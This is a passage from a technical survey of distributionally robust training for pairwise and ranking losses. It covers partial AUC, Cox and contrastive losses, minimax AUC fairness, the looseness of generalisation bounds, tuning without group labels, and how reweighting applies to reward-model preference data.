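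In a separate comparison with smaller vectors, the DRO version of the lifted-structure loss reached 70.5% on cars at $\gamma=1$, close to the original's 69.7%. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.001 raised this to 75.0%. On birds, no value of $\gamma$ changed the result by more than 0.6 points, so the benefit of tuning the penalty depends on the data.

Pair-level CVaR bounds within-group error. With $K=1{,}280$ in the batch of 640, the average of the $K$ largest losses is at least the average loss inside any set of 52 or more images (about 8% of the batch), because 52 images form 1,326 pairs, which is more than $K$. The bound may be loose, since the hardest pairs can be scattered across many classes, and it applies to a batch built with a fixed number of images per class. Recall@1 averages over all queries, so the reported gains could have come from classes the model already handled well.

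### Hard negatives and partial AUC

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *When AUC meets DRO*, give each positive example its own weights over the negatives to maximise partial AUC, which counts only the highest-scoring negatives. Partial AUC suits a screening test that nobody would use at a false positive rate above, say, 30%, because the order of the low-scoring negatives then has no practical effect. In the earlier example, the patients who died have scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and the survivors have 0.6 and 0.2, so the AUC is 0.75. If only the top half of the negatives count, the patients who died are compared only with the survivor who scored 0.6, and the partial AUC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.5.

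With CVaR, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\max_{p}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}p_j\,\ell\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big),\qquad p_j\le\frac{1}{\beta n_-},$$

where the weights $p$ sum to one for each positive. If the surrogate $\ell$ falls as the score difference grows, every positive has its largest losses against the highest-scoring negatives. The inner maximum therefore picks the top fraction $\beta$ of negatives, and the objective is exactly the surrogate for partial AUC. Setting $\beta=1$ gives ordinary AUC.

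In the dual form, each positive $i$ has its own threshold $s_i$. The resulting algorithm, SOPA, updates the thresholds and the model from random batches, so it never sorts all the negatives. For a given accuracy, the number of steps in its convergence guarantee is proportional to $1/\beta$.

A KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives a smooth alternative for each positive:

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}\Big).$$

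With the squared surrogate $(1-d)^2$ for a score difference $d$, the patient with a score of 0.4 has losses of 1.44 and 0.64 against the two survivors. Their mean is 1.04, and CVaR at $\beta=0.5$ is 1.44. The KL version gives 1.12 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.37 at $\lambda=0.1$. It approaches the mean as $\lambda$ grows and the maximum as $\lambda$ shrinks.

### Which errors does partial AUC cover?

In the earlier example of groups A and B, the model ranks perfectly within each group but scores B's five positives below A's 45 negatives. The table shows the worst case when a method can concentrate its weight on a tenth of the items it reweights.

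| Weights apply to | Worst case | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary AUC) | All 2,500 pairs | 0.91 |
| Negatives | Five of A's negatives, with all positives | 0.90 |
| Positives | B's five positives, with all negatives | 0.10 |
| Positives and negatives separately | B's five positives, with five of A's negatives | 0.00 |
| Pairs | The 225 wrong pairs and 25 correct ones | 0.10 |

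Partial AUC reweights the negatives. It bounds the anchor error of any subgroup that contains at least a fraction $\beta$ of the negatives, with all positives as references. It barely reflects the problem for B's positives, because each positive keeps the same weight however badly the model ranks it.

Two-way partial AUC also restricts the positives to those with the lowest scores. Zhu and colleagues obtain it by adding a second layer of DRO over the positives. The resulting surrogate bounds the error between any large enough subgroup of positives and any large enough subgroup of negatives, so it covers both within-group and cross-group errors without needing group labels.

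This worst case is also easy to find when the two classes have separate caps and the surrogate never rises with the score difference. The highest-scoring negatives are then the hardest references however the positives are weighted, and the lowest-scoring positives are the hardest anchors however the negatives are weighted. Sorting each class by score therefore solves the joint problem. General pairwise losses have no such common order, so finding their worst weights can be hard.

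### Why does a batch underestimate the KL loss?

The KL objective contains the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}$ over all negatives, but a batch contains only some of them. The batch average is an unbiased estimate of the full average, but its logarithm is too low on average. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so an overestimate raises it by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

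Suppose that, for one positive, 1% of the negatives have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0, with $\lambda=1$. The true average of $e^{\ell}$ is 2.47, and its logarithm is 0.91. A random batch of ten negatives has a 90% chance of containing no negatives with a loss of 5, in which case the estimate of the logarithm is zero. The estimate averages 0.27 over many batches.

The gradient has the same problem. On the full data, the hard negatives should receive 60% of this positive's weight. If the weights are rescaled to sum to one within each batch, the hard negatives receive 94% in a batch that contains exactly one of them, but most batches contain none, so their average share is 9%.

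A running estimate for each positive corrects this. The method, called SOPA-s, stores a number $u_i$ for every positive and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of positives and a batch of negatives.
2. For each positive in the batch, average $e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}$ over the batch's negatives, and move $u_i$ a fraction $\gamma_0$ of the way towards this average.
3. Give each pair the weight $e^{\ell_{ij}/\lambda}/u_i$, so that the divisor reflects earlier batches too.
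4. Take a gradient step on the model with these weights.

If $u_i$ has reached its true value of 2.47, a hard negative gets a weight of 60 when it appears, compared with 0.4 for an easy one. The hard negatives' average share is then 60%, which is correct. With a fixed model and $\gamma_0=0.1$, the running estimate is as precise as an average over 19 batches. During training the model keeps changing, so $u_i$ lags behind its true value. It also updates only when its positive is in the batch, so the number of steps in the convergence guarantee grows with the number of positives. SOPA doesn't need this running estimate, because with the thresholds fixed its objective is a plain average over pairs.

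The measured benefit of the running estimate is small. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma_0$ to 0.9 in their main tests, which gives earlier batches little weight. In a separate test, they tried other values, including $\gamma_0=1$, which uses only the current batch. Lowering $\gamma_0$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the partial AUC from 0.746 to 0.751 on the CIFAR-100 photographs but left it at about 0.872 on CIFAR-10. On a molecular dataset with very few positives, the same change lowered the partial AUC from 0.869 to 0.850, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

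SOPA had the highest partial AUC of the eight methods on all three image datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, under 2% of which were positive, its partial AUC for false positive rates up to 0.3 was 0.809, compared with 0.794 for the best earlier method, 0.778 for SOPA-s and 0.765 for ordinary classification training. Standard deviations were up to 0.025. These tests measure how well a model ranks positives above hard negatives, whichever subgroups those negatives come from.

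### Temperature in contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains a model to make an anchor more similar to a matching example than to $n$ others. Let $s_+$ be the similarity to the match and $s_j$ the similarity to another example. One common form of the loss, multiplied by its temperature $\tau$, is

$$\tau\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{(s_j-s_+)/\tau}.$$

This is the KL formula above with pair loss $s_j-s_+$ and $\lambda=\tau$, apart from the constant $\tau\log n$. The temperature therefore sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the hardest references. A non-matching example with similarity 0.8 gets 20 times the weight of one with 0.5 at $\tau=0.1$, but only 1.8 times at $\tau=0.5$. Some versions also include the match in the sum, which adds a reference with zero loss, as in the multi-similarity loss.

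The Cox loss has the same form with a temperature of 1. In the example where three patients have $e^f$ values of 1, 1 and 4, patient 3 gets two thirds of the weight in patient 1's loss. Ordinary Cox and contrastive training therefore already apply a worst case over each anchor's references, but they average over the anchors, so they do not protect a subgroup of anchors with high loss.

### Minimax AUC over labelled groups

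When the data have group labels, a modeller can sort the pairs by the groups of their two members and apply group DRO to the resulting sets. Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, do this for two groups and two labels, which gives four AUCs:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,R_{ab}(\theta),\qquad w_{ab}\ge0,\quad\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}=1.$$

Here $R_{ab}$ is the average surrogate loss for positives from group $a$ against negatives from group $b$. The objective covers within-group error and cross-group error in both directions, no matter how few pairs a combination has. Like group DRO, it doesn't protect a subgroup inside a labelled group.

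Yang and colleagues argue that the four AUCs belong in one objective, and give a hiring example. Suppose a qualified candidate of either sex ranks above an unqualified candidate of the same sex 80% of the time, but above an unqualified candidate of the other sex only 60% of the time. The two within-group AUCs are equal and so are the two cross-group AUCs, but a qualified woman still fares worse against unqualified men than against unqualified women. If most applicants are men, the 60% figure affects her more than the 80% figure.

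The algorithm initially weights each combination by its share of the pairs. It then alternates a gradient step on the weighted loss with the exponential weight update from group DRO. In the example of groups A and B, B's positives against A's negatives start with a weight of 0.09. With the logistic surrogate and a step size of 1 for the weights, this weight rises to 0.12 after one update. It would reach 0.61 after ten updates if the model stayed the same.

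Each batch contains a sample from every combination of group and label, which keeps the batch estimate of each $R_{ab}$ unbiased. Purely random batches could often miss a combination. In the Bank dataset, which concerns who will open a term deposit, about 5% of clients are in the smaller group and 12% of all clients are positives. If both groups had the same rate of positives, more than half of random batches of 100 would contain no positive from the smaller group.

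For neural networks, the convergence theorem guarantees only a solution close to a point where the worst-case training loss is nearly flat. The bound on the number of steps is of order $\epsilon^{-8}$ for a tolerance $\epsilon$, so halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 256. The theorem does not rule out a poor local minimum, although the paper's conclusion describes the result as convergence to the optimal solution. Yang and colleagues leave the error on new data to future work.

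The table compares the minimax method with one that penalises the difference between the two cross-group AUCs. The figures are test-data averages over 25 runs, and the ratio is the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest.

| Dataset | Groups | Minimax: overall AUC | Minimax: ratio | Cross-group penalty: overall AUC | Cross-group penalty: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 0.901 | 0.953 | 0.894 | 0.950 |
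| Bank (deposits) | Age | 0.907 | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.836 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.741 | 0.961 | 0.738 | 0.939 |
| Default (credit) | Sex | 0.767 | 0.968 | 0.763 | 0.952 |

The minimax method kept over 99% of the overall AUC achieved by ordinary AUC training on Adult and Bank, and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that the increase may come from starting with the ordinary model's parameters. A method that forced all four AUCs to be equal had similar ratios but lost much more overall AUC.

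The ratio can improve because the highest AUC falls, so it does not show which method has the higher minimum. The overall AUC is an average of the four AUCs, so the lowest is at least the ratio times the overall AUC and at most the overall AUC. On Bank, the lowest AUC is therefore between roughly 0.78 and 0.91 for the minimax method and between 0.76 and 0.91 for the penalty. The two methods' ranges overlap on all four datasets.

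Other experiments support including all four combinations. In a simulation with equally many examples of each group and label, ordinary AUC training learned almost nothing about the order within one group, although it did well on the other three AUCs. The minimax method separated that group's positives from its negatives but gave lower scores to the other group's positives. On the Adult dataset, using only the within-group AUCs barely reduced cross-group error, and using only the cross-group AUCs did not reliably reduce the within-group gap.

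### Patient subpopulations

The evidence for robust training is much weaker on hospital records. Pfohl and colleagues found that the only improvement from DRO in predicting hospital deaths across the main database was slightly better calibration (agreement between predicted and actual death rates) for patients over 75. For readmission within 30 days, they found no improvement over ordinary training. Two simpler alternatives, balancing the groups in each batch and training a separate model for each group, also rarely helped, but they typically did better than DRO.

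Group DRO compares groups by their average loss, which depends on how common the outcome is. About 4.1% of patients over 75 died, compared with 0.6% of those between 30 and 45. A model that predicted each group's death rate would have a loss of 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Group DRO would therefore give more weight to the older patients even if the model had made no avoidable mistakes. One variant subtracts this baseline loss before comparing the groups. When patients were grouped by age, it lost the least performance of the DRO variants.

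The AUC-based variant raises a group's weight according to $1-\text{AUC}$ within that group. Unlike Yang and colleagues' method, it uses AUC only to set the group weights and trains the model on the ordinary classification loss. Pfohl and colleagues chose this design because training directly on AUC is unlikely to give well-calibrated probabilities. The variant protects groups with a low within-group AUC but ignores how patients in different groups are ranked relative to each other. Its weights may also be very noisy. A random batch of 512 patients would contain an average of 0.4 deaths among patients under 30, so that group's AUC would usually be undefined within a batch.

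The setup may have put DRO at a disadvantage. Pfohl and colleagues fixed the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularisation) at the values that worked best for ordinary training, instead of tuning regularisation for the worst group as Sagawa and colleagues did. The hospital datasets were also large, and Pfohl and colleagues note that DRO might help more with smaller datasets, simpler models or more extreme imbalance.

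Another possible reason Yang and colleagues report better results is that they measured different errors from Pfohl and colleagues. On COMPAS and Default, the ordinary model's gaps were mainly between cross-group AUCs, and shifting one group's scores can often reduce such gaps. These shifts do not affect the within-group AUCs that Pfohl and colleagues measured. Improving those requires better information about the group's members, and Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on poorly served groups or adding features that make their outcomes easier to predict.

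## What do the guarantees say about the worst subgroup?

A low robust loss on the training data limits a subgroup's ranking error only if the robust loss is about as low in the population, the ambiguity set contains the subgroup, and a low surrogate loss implies few wrongly ordered pairs. These conditions must also hold for the model that training selects, which is harder to prove than for a model fixed in advance. Each step of the proof loosens the bound, and for pairwise losses the final bound is often too loose to use.

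### How large must the chi-squared set be?

Let $Q$ be a subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$ and let $L$ be its density relative to the population $P$, so that $L$ is at most $1/\alpha$. In the version without the factor of one half, its chi-squared divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(L-1)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-1\le\frac1\alpha-1.$$

The first equality holds because $L$ averages to one over the population, and the second because weighting the population by $L$ gives the subgroup. The bound is exact for a subgroup that makes up exactly $\alpha$ of the population and contains everyone with certain features. The smallest radius that covers every subgroup of at least 10% is therefore 9.

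Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81 at $\alpha=0.1$, and Hu and Chen adopt it. The proof replaces $(L-1)^2$ everywhere with its largest possible value, although $L$ can be that large only inside the subgroup. The dual constant in both papers also doubles the radius, to 162.

| Radius | Dual constant | Smallest share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 9, the radius needed at $\alpha=0.1$ | 3.16 | 10% |
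| 81, the radius stated in both papers | 9.06 | 1.2% |
| 162, the radius their dual constant covers | 12.77 | 0.6% |

A modeller who sets $\alpha=0.1$ in either paper's formula therefore guards against subgroups as small as 0.6%. For $\alpha$ above one half, the stated radius is too small, because squaring a number below one reduces it. At $\alpha=0.8$, the stated radius is 0.06 but the radius needed is 0.25. This shortfall rarely matters when the aim is to protect minorities.

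An oversized radius loosens the bound. For a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a model with an overall error rate of $p$, the worst case in a chi-squared set of radius $r$ is $p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$ and CVaR is $p/\alpha$, both capped at 1. Every entry in the next table is a valid bound on the error of any subgroup with a share of at least 10%.

| Overall error rate | CVaR | Chi-squared, radius 9 | Chi-squared, radius 162 |
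|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

CVaR gives the tightest guarantee because its uncertainty set contains only actual subpopulations. Hashimoto and colleagues chose chi-squared because it is easy to optimise and did better than other divergences in their tests.

The difference matters for Hashimoto and colleagues' guarantee about repeated training, in which badly served users leave. They prove that a group's share stays above $\alpha$ if the robust loss stays below a limit in every round. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of new users, each user's chance of staying is 0.9 times their group's accuracy, and $\alpha=0.2$. The limit is then an error rate of 17%. CVaR meets it if the overall error rate is at most 3.3%. The overall rate must be at most 0.6% for chi-squared DRO with the smallest sufficient radius, 4, and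 at most 0.09% with the papers' dual constant. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to verify in practice.

A subgroup with a fraction $\alpha=0.1$ of the people has about 1% of the pairs, so a method that reweights pairs needs a radius of $1/\alpha^2-1=99$ and a dual constant of 10 to cover the subgroup's within-group error. The radius of 162 is larger, but it does not protect within-group error in Hu and Chen's method, because that method reweights anchors rather than pairs.

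### From a low loss to a correct order

A wrongly ordered pair has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2=0.69$. The share of wrong pairs is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69, so a subgroup with an average loss of 0.2 has at most 29% of its pairs in the wrong order. The bound can be very loose, because a correctly ordered pair also has a loss near 0.69 if its two scores are close. In the example of groups A and B, all pairs within a group are correctly ordered, but the scores of positives and negatives differ by only 0.1. The loss on those pairs is 0.64, so the bound guarantees only that at most 93% of them are wrong.

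The Cox loss bounds ranking errors more tightly for one patient than for a subgroup. If a patient ranks below $k$ people who lived longer, the loss is at least $\log(1+k)$, so a patient with 999 references and a loss of 3.45 ranks below at most 30 of them. A subgroup can have the same average loss if half its members have a loss near zero and the other half have a loss of $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ because they rank just below all 999 references. Half of the subgroup's comparisons are then wrong, as they would be on average in a random order.

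Random variation in survival times also loosens the bound. If 1,000 patients have identical risks and scores and all of them die, the average Cox loss is 5.91, and the expected average for any subgroup defined by features is the same. CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 6.86, because it averages the losses of only the 100 patients who happened to die first.

Replacing the surrogate with the true ranking error would remove the first of these problems but create another. With a 0–1 loss over pairs, the chi-squared worst case and CVaR depend only on the overall error rate and never fall as it rises, so maximising the ordinary AUC would also minimise the robust error. Anchor reweighting avoids this because an anchor's error can take values between 0 and 1. In the example of groups A and B, the worst case at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.9, the anchor error of B's positives. If the same number of wrong pairs were spread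 evenly over all the positives, the worst case would be 0.09.

### How informative is the bound for the Cox model?

For sample splitting, Hu and Chen prove that the robust loss on the training data approaches its population value at rate $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. Their corollary for a linear Cox model gives explicit constants, so a reader can calculate its guarantee for a realistic dataset. The corollary assumes that deaths and censoring occur at a fixed list of times, each with probability at least $\zeta$, and that features and parameters have length at most one.

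The bound on the gap between the two robust losses has two terms. With $\alpha=0.1$, nine features and 10,000 patients, half of them anchors and half references, the first term is about 5,100 and the second, which grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, is at least 142,000 even with just two equally likely times. No patient's loss can exceed 10.5 under these assumptions, so the gap can't either, and the bound adds no information.

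The corollary also requires a minimum sample size, which is over 100 million patients in this example. The bound would first fall below the largest possible loss at about 900 billion patients. Hu and Chen's largest dataset has 28,018 patients. Using the smaller dual constant of 3.16 would divide the bound by 16 but still leave it at about 9,000.

The actual sampling error is far smaller. For CVaR with 5,000 anchors, a fixed model and fixed references, the large-sample standard error is at most 0.45 for losses between 0 and 10.5. The theorem's value is therefore qualitative, in that it shows the split objective converges to a definite population quantity. Nobody has shown this for the shortcut of putting coupled losses into the standard formula.

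The theorem also has a gap for trained models. The proof in Hu and Chen's appendix covers all thresholds $\eta$ by using a fine grid of them, and all patients' features by using a finite set of points, but it does not do the same for the parameters $\theta$. The bound therefore holds for any one model chosen before seeing the data, whereas training chooses a model because its loss on those data is low. Such selection can be very misleading. For example, among 1,000 independent models that rank at random, the best would have an AUC of about 0.80 on 20 positives and 20 negatives.

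A standard argument would close this gap for the linear Cox model. Under the corollary's assumptions, a patient's loss changes by at most twice the distance between two parameter vectors, so a grid of parameter vectors can stand in for all of them. With nine features and 10,000 patients, this would make the first term about 50% larger. The same argument would give a much larger bound for a neural network with millions of parameters.

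### Rates for trained models

When each loss term depends on one example, Duchi and Namkoong do cover the trained model. Their divergences grow like the $k$th power of the density ratio, with $k=2$ for chi-squared. The trained model's robust loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$ if $k$ is at least 2, and of order $n^{-(k-1)/k}$ if $k$ is between 1 and 2, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving this excess takes about four times as much data for chi-squared, eight times for $k=1.5$ and 2,048 times for $k=1.1$. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, because allowing very large weights requires accurate estimates of rare, extreme losses. Under smoothness conditions, the parameters converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, which makes confidence intervals possible.

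Even when the robust loss is low, a subgroup can do worse than it would under average-loss training, because CVaR ignores increases in losses that stay below its threshold. DRO may also offer no improvement. Duchi and Namkoong show that in linear regression with a correct model and symmetric, single-peaked noise, the true parameters minimise both the average and the robust loss, so DRO has the same population solution but may estimate it less precisely.

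Narrowing the ambiguity set to shifts in the features makes the bound tighter but slows convergence. Duchi and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$ for $d$ features, where $p$ is the power in their dual. With nine features and $p=2$, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. But the method did well in their experiments even with many features. They suspect the rate is pessimistic, because their training objective underestimates the target by at most order $n^{-1/4}$, and only its overestimate shrinks at the slower rate.

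Wassily Hoeffding showed how to handle the dependence between pairs in the U-statistics that arise from pairwise losses. If $n$ examples are split into $n/2$ pairs that share no examples, the pairs are independent. Averaging the loss over all pairs gives the same result as averaging it within each such split and then across all possible splits, so the usual bound for $n/2$ independent pairs also holds for the full average. For a fixed model, the estimated share of wrong pairs among 10,000 examples is therefore within 0.019 of the true share with 95% confidence. For a subgroup of 1,000, the margin is 0.061.

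Stéphan Clémençon, Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis extended such bounds in 2008 to models selected by training. The excess ranking error is of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $V$ measures how rich the class of models is, and it can shrink faster when the labels contain little noise. These results cover training that minimises the average loss.

Hoeffding's bound also applies to CVaR over pairs, because the dual of CVaR is an average over pairs when the model and threshold are fixed. However, the dual divides by the share of pairs that fall inside the subgroup, which is 0.01 for a subgroup with 10% of the population. With 10,000 examples, the margin is then 1.9 times the range of the loss. The true error is usually much smaller. For example, if the worst pairs are exactly those inside one such subgroup, the standard error is about 0.06 times the range. The argument does not cover DRO over anchors,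 because its objective is not an average over pairs.

For labelled groups, precision depends on the size of the smallest group. With 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, a fixed classifier's error on that group has a margin of 0.21 when the intervals for all four groups must hold jointly with 95% confidence. For a cross-group AUC, precision depends on the number of positives in one group or negatives in the other, whichever is smaller. With 20 positives, the margin is 0.30 even if there are far more negatives. Both margins are for fixed models and are optimistic for a model chosen by training.

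### Networks that fit every group

The link between training loss and population loss fails most clearly in large neural networks. If a network fits every training example, its training loss is close to zero under every reweighting. The DRO objective is then nearly the same for all such networks, although they may perform very differently on new members of a minority.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. With standard regularisation, average-loss training and group DRO both fitted nearly all the training photographs in every group, and both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group of test photographs. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, the network could no longer fit all the training photographs. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while that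 of average-loss training fell to 37.8%. Group DRO's average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

The same failure can occur with pairwise losses. If a network orders every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a large number brings both the logistic loss and the Cox loss close to zero. This removes the signal DRO would use to find badly served anchors. Limiting the size of the scores prevents this, but the modeller has to choose the limit, and Sagawa and colleagues tuned theirs on labelled validation groups.

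### Checking a model after training

Held-out data avoid most of these problems, because the model no longer depends on the data that measure its error. The dual form of CVaR gives a simple test. Let $e_i$ be the anchor error of held-out example $i$, between 0 and 1. For any $\eta$ between 0 and 1 fixed before looking at the $n$ held-out anchors, the anchor error of every subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

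$$\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\eta)_++\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This follows from Hoeffding's bound, since every fixed $\eta$ gives an upper limit on CVaR. A modeller can choose $\eta$ on validation data.

For AUC, the references add little uncertainty. A positive's anchor error is the share of negatives with a higher score, so it depends only on the distribution of the negatives' scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that 5,000 held-out negatives estimate this share to within 0.019 for every possible score at once, with 95% confidence.

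Suppose a hospital also has 10,000 held-out positives, and the lowest-scoring tenth of them have an average anchor error of 0.30. With a well-chosen $\eta$, the margin for the positives is 0.12, so every subgroup with at least a tenth of the positives has an anchor error of at most 0.44, with 90% confidence overall. A large-sample approximation would reduce this margin to 0.05 or less. With only 500 positives, the two margins would be 0.55 and 0.22 respectively.

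Guarantees on within-group error are much weaker when the groups are unlabelled. Suppose the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal spread and the AUC is 0.99. Among pairs of a positive from the lowest-scoring tenth and a negative from the highest-scoring tenth, the positive scores lower 58% of the time. These people could form a subgroup, so any bound that covers every subgroup of this size must allow a within-group error of 58%. A hospital therefore needs to know who belongs to a group to show that a model ranks patients well within it.

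A compromise is to consider only subgroups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and sex. Mike Li, Hongseok Namkoong and Shangzhou Xia proposed a way to do this for ordinary losses in 2021. Their method uses one part of the data to learn to predict each person's loss from the attributes, and another part to estimate the average loss of the worst subgroup. This averages out much of the random variation between similar people. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical risks, an accurate prediction would be 5.91 for everyone, which is also the correct worst case. CVaR on the individual losses gave 6.86. Applying the method to anchor errors would also require held-out references.

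### Choosing alpha without group labels

In principle, $\alpha$ is chosen according to the smallest subgroup to protect, but modellers often tune it, and the value that works best need not equal any group's share. Hu and Chen choose settings by minimising a fairness measure on validation data, while allowing accuracy to fall by up to 5%. Both measures they use for this require group labels, so their experiments do not show how well the method works when nobody knows the groups.

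Duchi and Namkoong suggest a procedure that needs no labels, although they regard the general choice of divergence and radius as an open problem:

1. Sort the training data by outcome and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Hold out a fifth of each group and combine the rest into one training set.
3. Train a model for each candidate divergence and radius.
4. Choose the model with the lowest loss on its worst held-out group.

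If a small sample from a poorly served subpopulation is available, they tune on that instead. In their simulations, both approaches performed well on the worst subpopulation, with a moderate increase in average loss. Tuning on the small sample worked even for rare subgroups that differed considerably from it.

The first approach does not transfer directly to pairwise losses. For AUC, sorting by outcome separates the positives from the negatives, so most of the five groups would contain no pairs to compare. For the Cox loss, the group with the earliest deaths has the highest loss almost automatically. If 1,000 patients have equal scores and all of them die, the first fifth to die have an average loss of 6.80 and the last fifth 4.32. Dividing the data by a feature such as age would avoid both problems, but the modeller would have to decide which features matter.

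Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a modeller can tune the threshold $\eta$ instead of $\alpha$. In their simulated classification task, they fixed $\eta$ at 0.95, the best value for $\alpha=0.2$. The model was still 75% accurate on a minority that made up 1% of the data. Their dual constant at $\alpha=0.2$ already covers minority shares down to 3%, which may explain part of this result.

Another option is to choose the model with the lowest tail loss on validation data, as Kim and colleagues did. The comparison needs the same $\alpha$ for every model, because CVaR rises as $\alpha$ falls and comparing each model at its own training value would favour large values. For example, a modeller who wants to protect subgroups of 10% could train with several values of $\alpha$ and compare all the models by their held-out CVaR at 0.1. If the same 10,000 anchors are also used for the final guarantee,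 choosing among five models raises the margin from 0.12 to 0.15.

For pairwise losses, the tail of anchor errors is a better criterion than the tail of the surrogate, which can favour models with nearly equal scores. The number of held-out anchors then limits how small the protected share can be. With 2,000 anchors and a share of 1%, the tail contains 20 people, and the standard error of their average error can be as high as 0.22.

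## Do reward models have the same problem?

Standard DRO applies to a reward model without sample splitting if the modeller treats each recorded comparison as one data point. But comparisons that share a prompt, a response or an annotator are still coupled, so the modeller has to decide which of these to reweight, and each choice protects different people.

### When a comparison is one data point

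A recorded comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and its Bradley-Terry loss depends only on those three texts and the model. If comparison $i$ has weight $q_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, the risk is $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$. This is linear in the weights, so the duals for CVaR and chi-squared DRO apply unchanged. The AUC risk was quadratic because a shift in the population changes both members of every pair. Preference data avoid this because the pairs are already fixed when the data are recorded, and annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

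*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to plain averages of the loss over each labelled group's comparisons.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) separates the distribution of a comparison into three parts: the prompt, the two responses and the label for which response won. It lets only the label's probability shift, because a worst case over all three parts can put weight on very unlikely prompts. This guards against unreliable labels but gives no extra weight to a rare kind of prompt.

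Linearity is enough to compute the worst case on the training data. A guarantee for new data also requires the comparisons to be independent draws, which they aren't in most preference datasets.

### Rankings, ratings and lists

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could contribute to up to eight separate updates. The team stopped the overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the batch as one element and averaging their losses. The model then had to process each response only once.

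Averaging also changes the weights. Without it, a prompt with nine responses has 36 pairs and counts six times as much as a prompt with four responses, which has six pairs. Averaging in effect makes the prompt the data point. Each prompt's average loss depends only on that prompt, so the risk is linear in the prompts' weights and standard DRO applies again.

Lambert (2025, revised September 2026) reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still typically keep a prompt's comparisons in one batch and average them. He also describes the Plackett-Luce loss, which the developers of the Starling models used and which treats a whole ranking as a series of choices. The probability of each choice is $e^{r}$ for the chosen response, divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the responses not yet placed.

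This is the Cox loss with responses instead of patients. The Cox sum can cover the whole dataset, but this sum covers only the responses to one prompt, so the complete ranking of those responses can serve as one data point.

Some pairs come from ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and about 1,500 people, the participants scored responses from 0 to 100. If one person rates four responses, a developer can form six pairs. Each rating enters three of them, so one careless rating can spoil all three. According to Lambert, developers most often keep only which response scored higher, not by how much.

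It is reasonable to treat the higher-rated of two responses as better if the same person rated both, but not if different people did. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 PRISM users to convert a reward model's score into that user's rating, and pulled each line towards the average to reduce noise. These lines predicted held-out ratings with 8.58% less error than a single line for everybody. Since people use the scale differently, a 70 from one person and a 60 from another do not show which response is better.

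### The worst tenth of what?

Suppose ten annotators each judge the same ten prompts, giving 100 comparisons. Ten comparisons, one from each annotator and one on each prompt, have a loss of 3.0, perhaps because somebody clicked the wrong button. One annotator, J, has unusual tastes, and J's other nine comparisons have a loss of 1.2. The model also does poorly on one prompt, a question in Spanish, where the remaining eight comparisons have a loss of 1.0. All other comparisons have a loss of 0.2.

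| What the weights apply to | Worst tenth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The ten with a loss of 3.0 | 3.00 |
| Prompts | The Spanish question | 1.22 |
| Annotators | Annotator J | 1.38 |

Reweighting comparisons gives a valid bound for annotator J and for the Spanish question, because each accounts for a tenth of the comparisons. But the bound is loose, and nine of J's ten comparisons get no weight in training. Reweighting prompts protects users who ask questions like the Spanish one, regardless of who judged the answers. Reweighting annotators protects people who share J's tastes, but only on average over the prompts, and it cannot single out a topic that every annotator judged.

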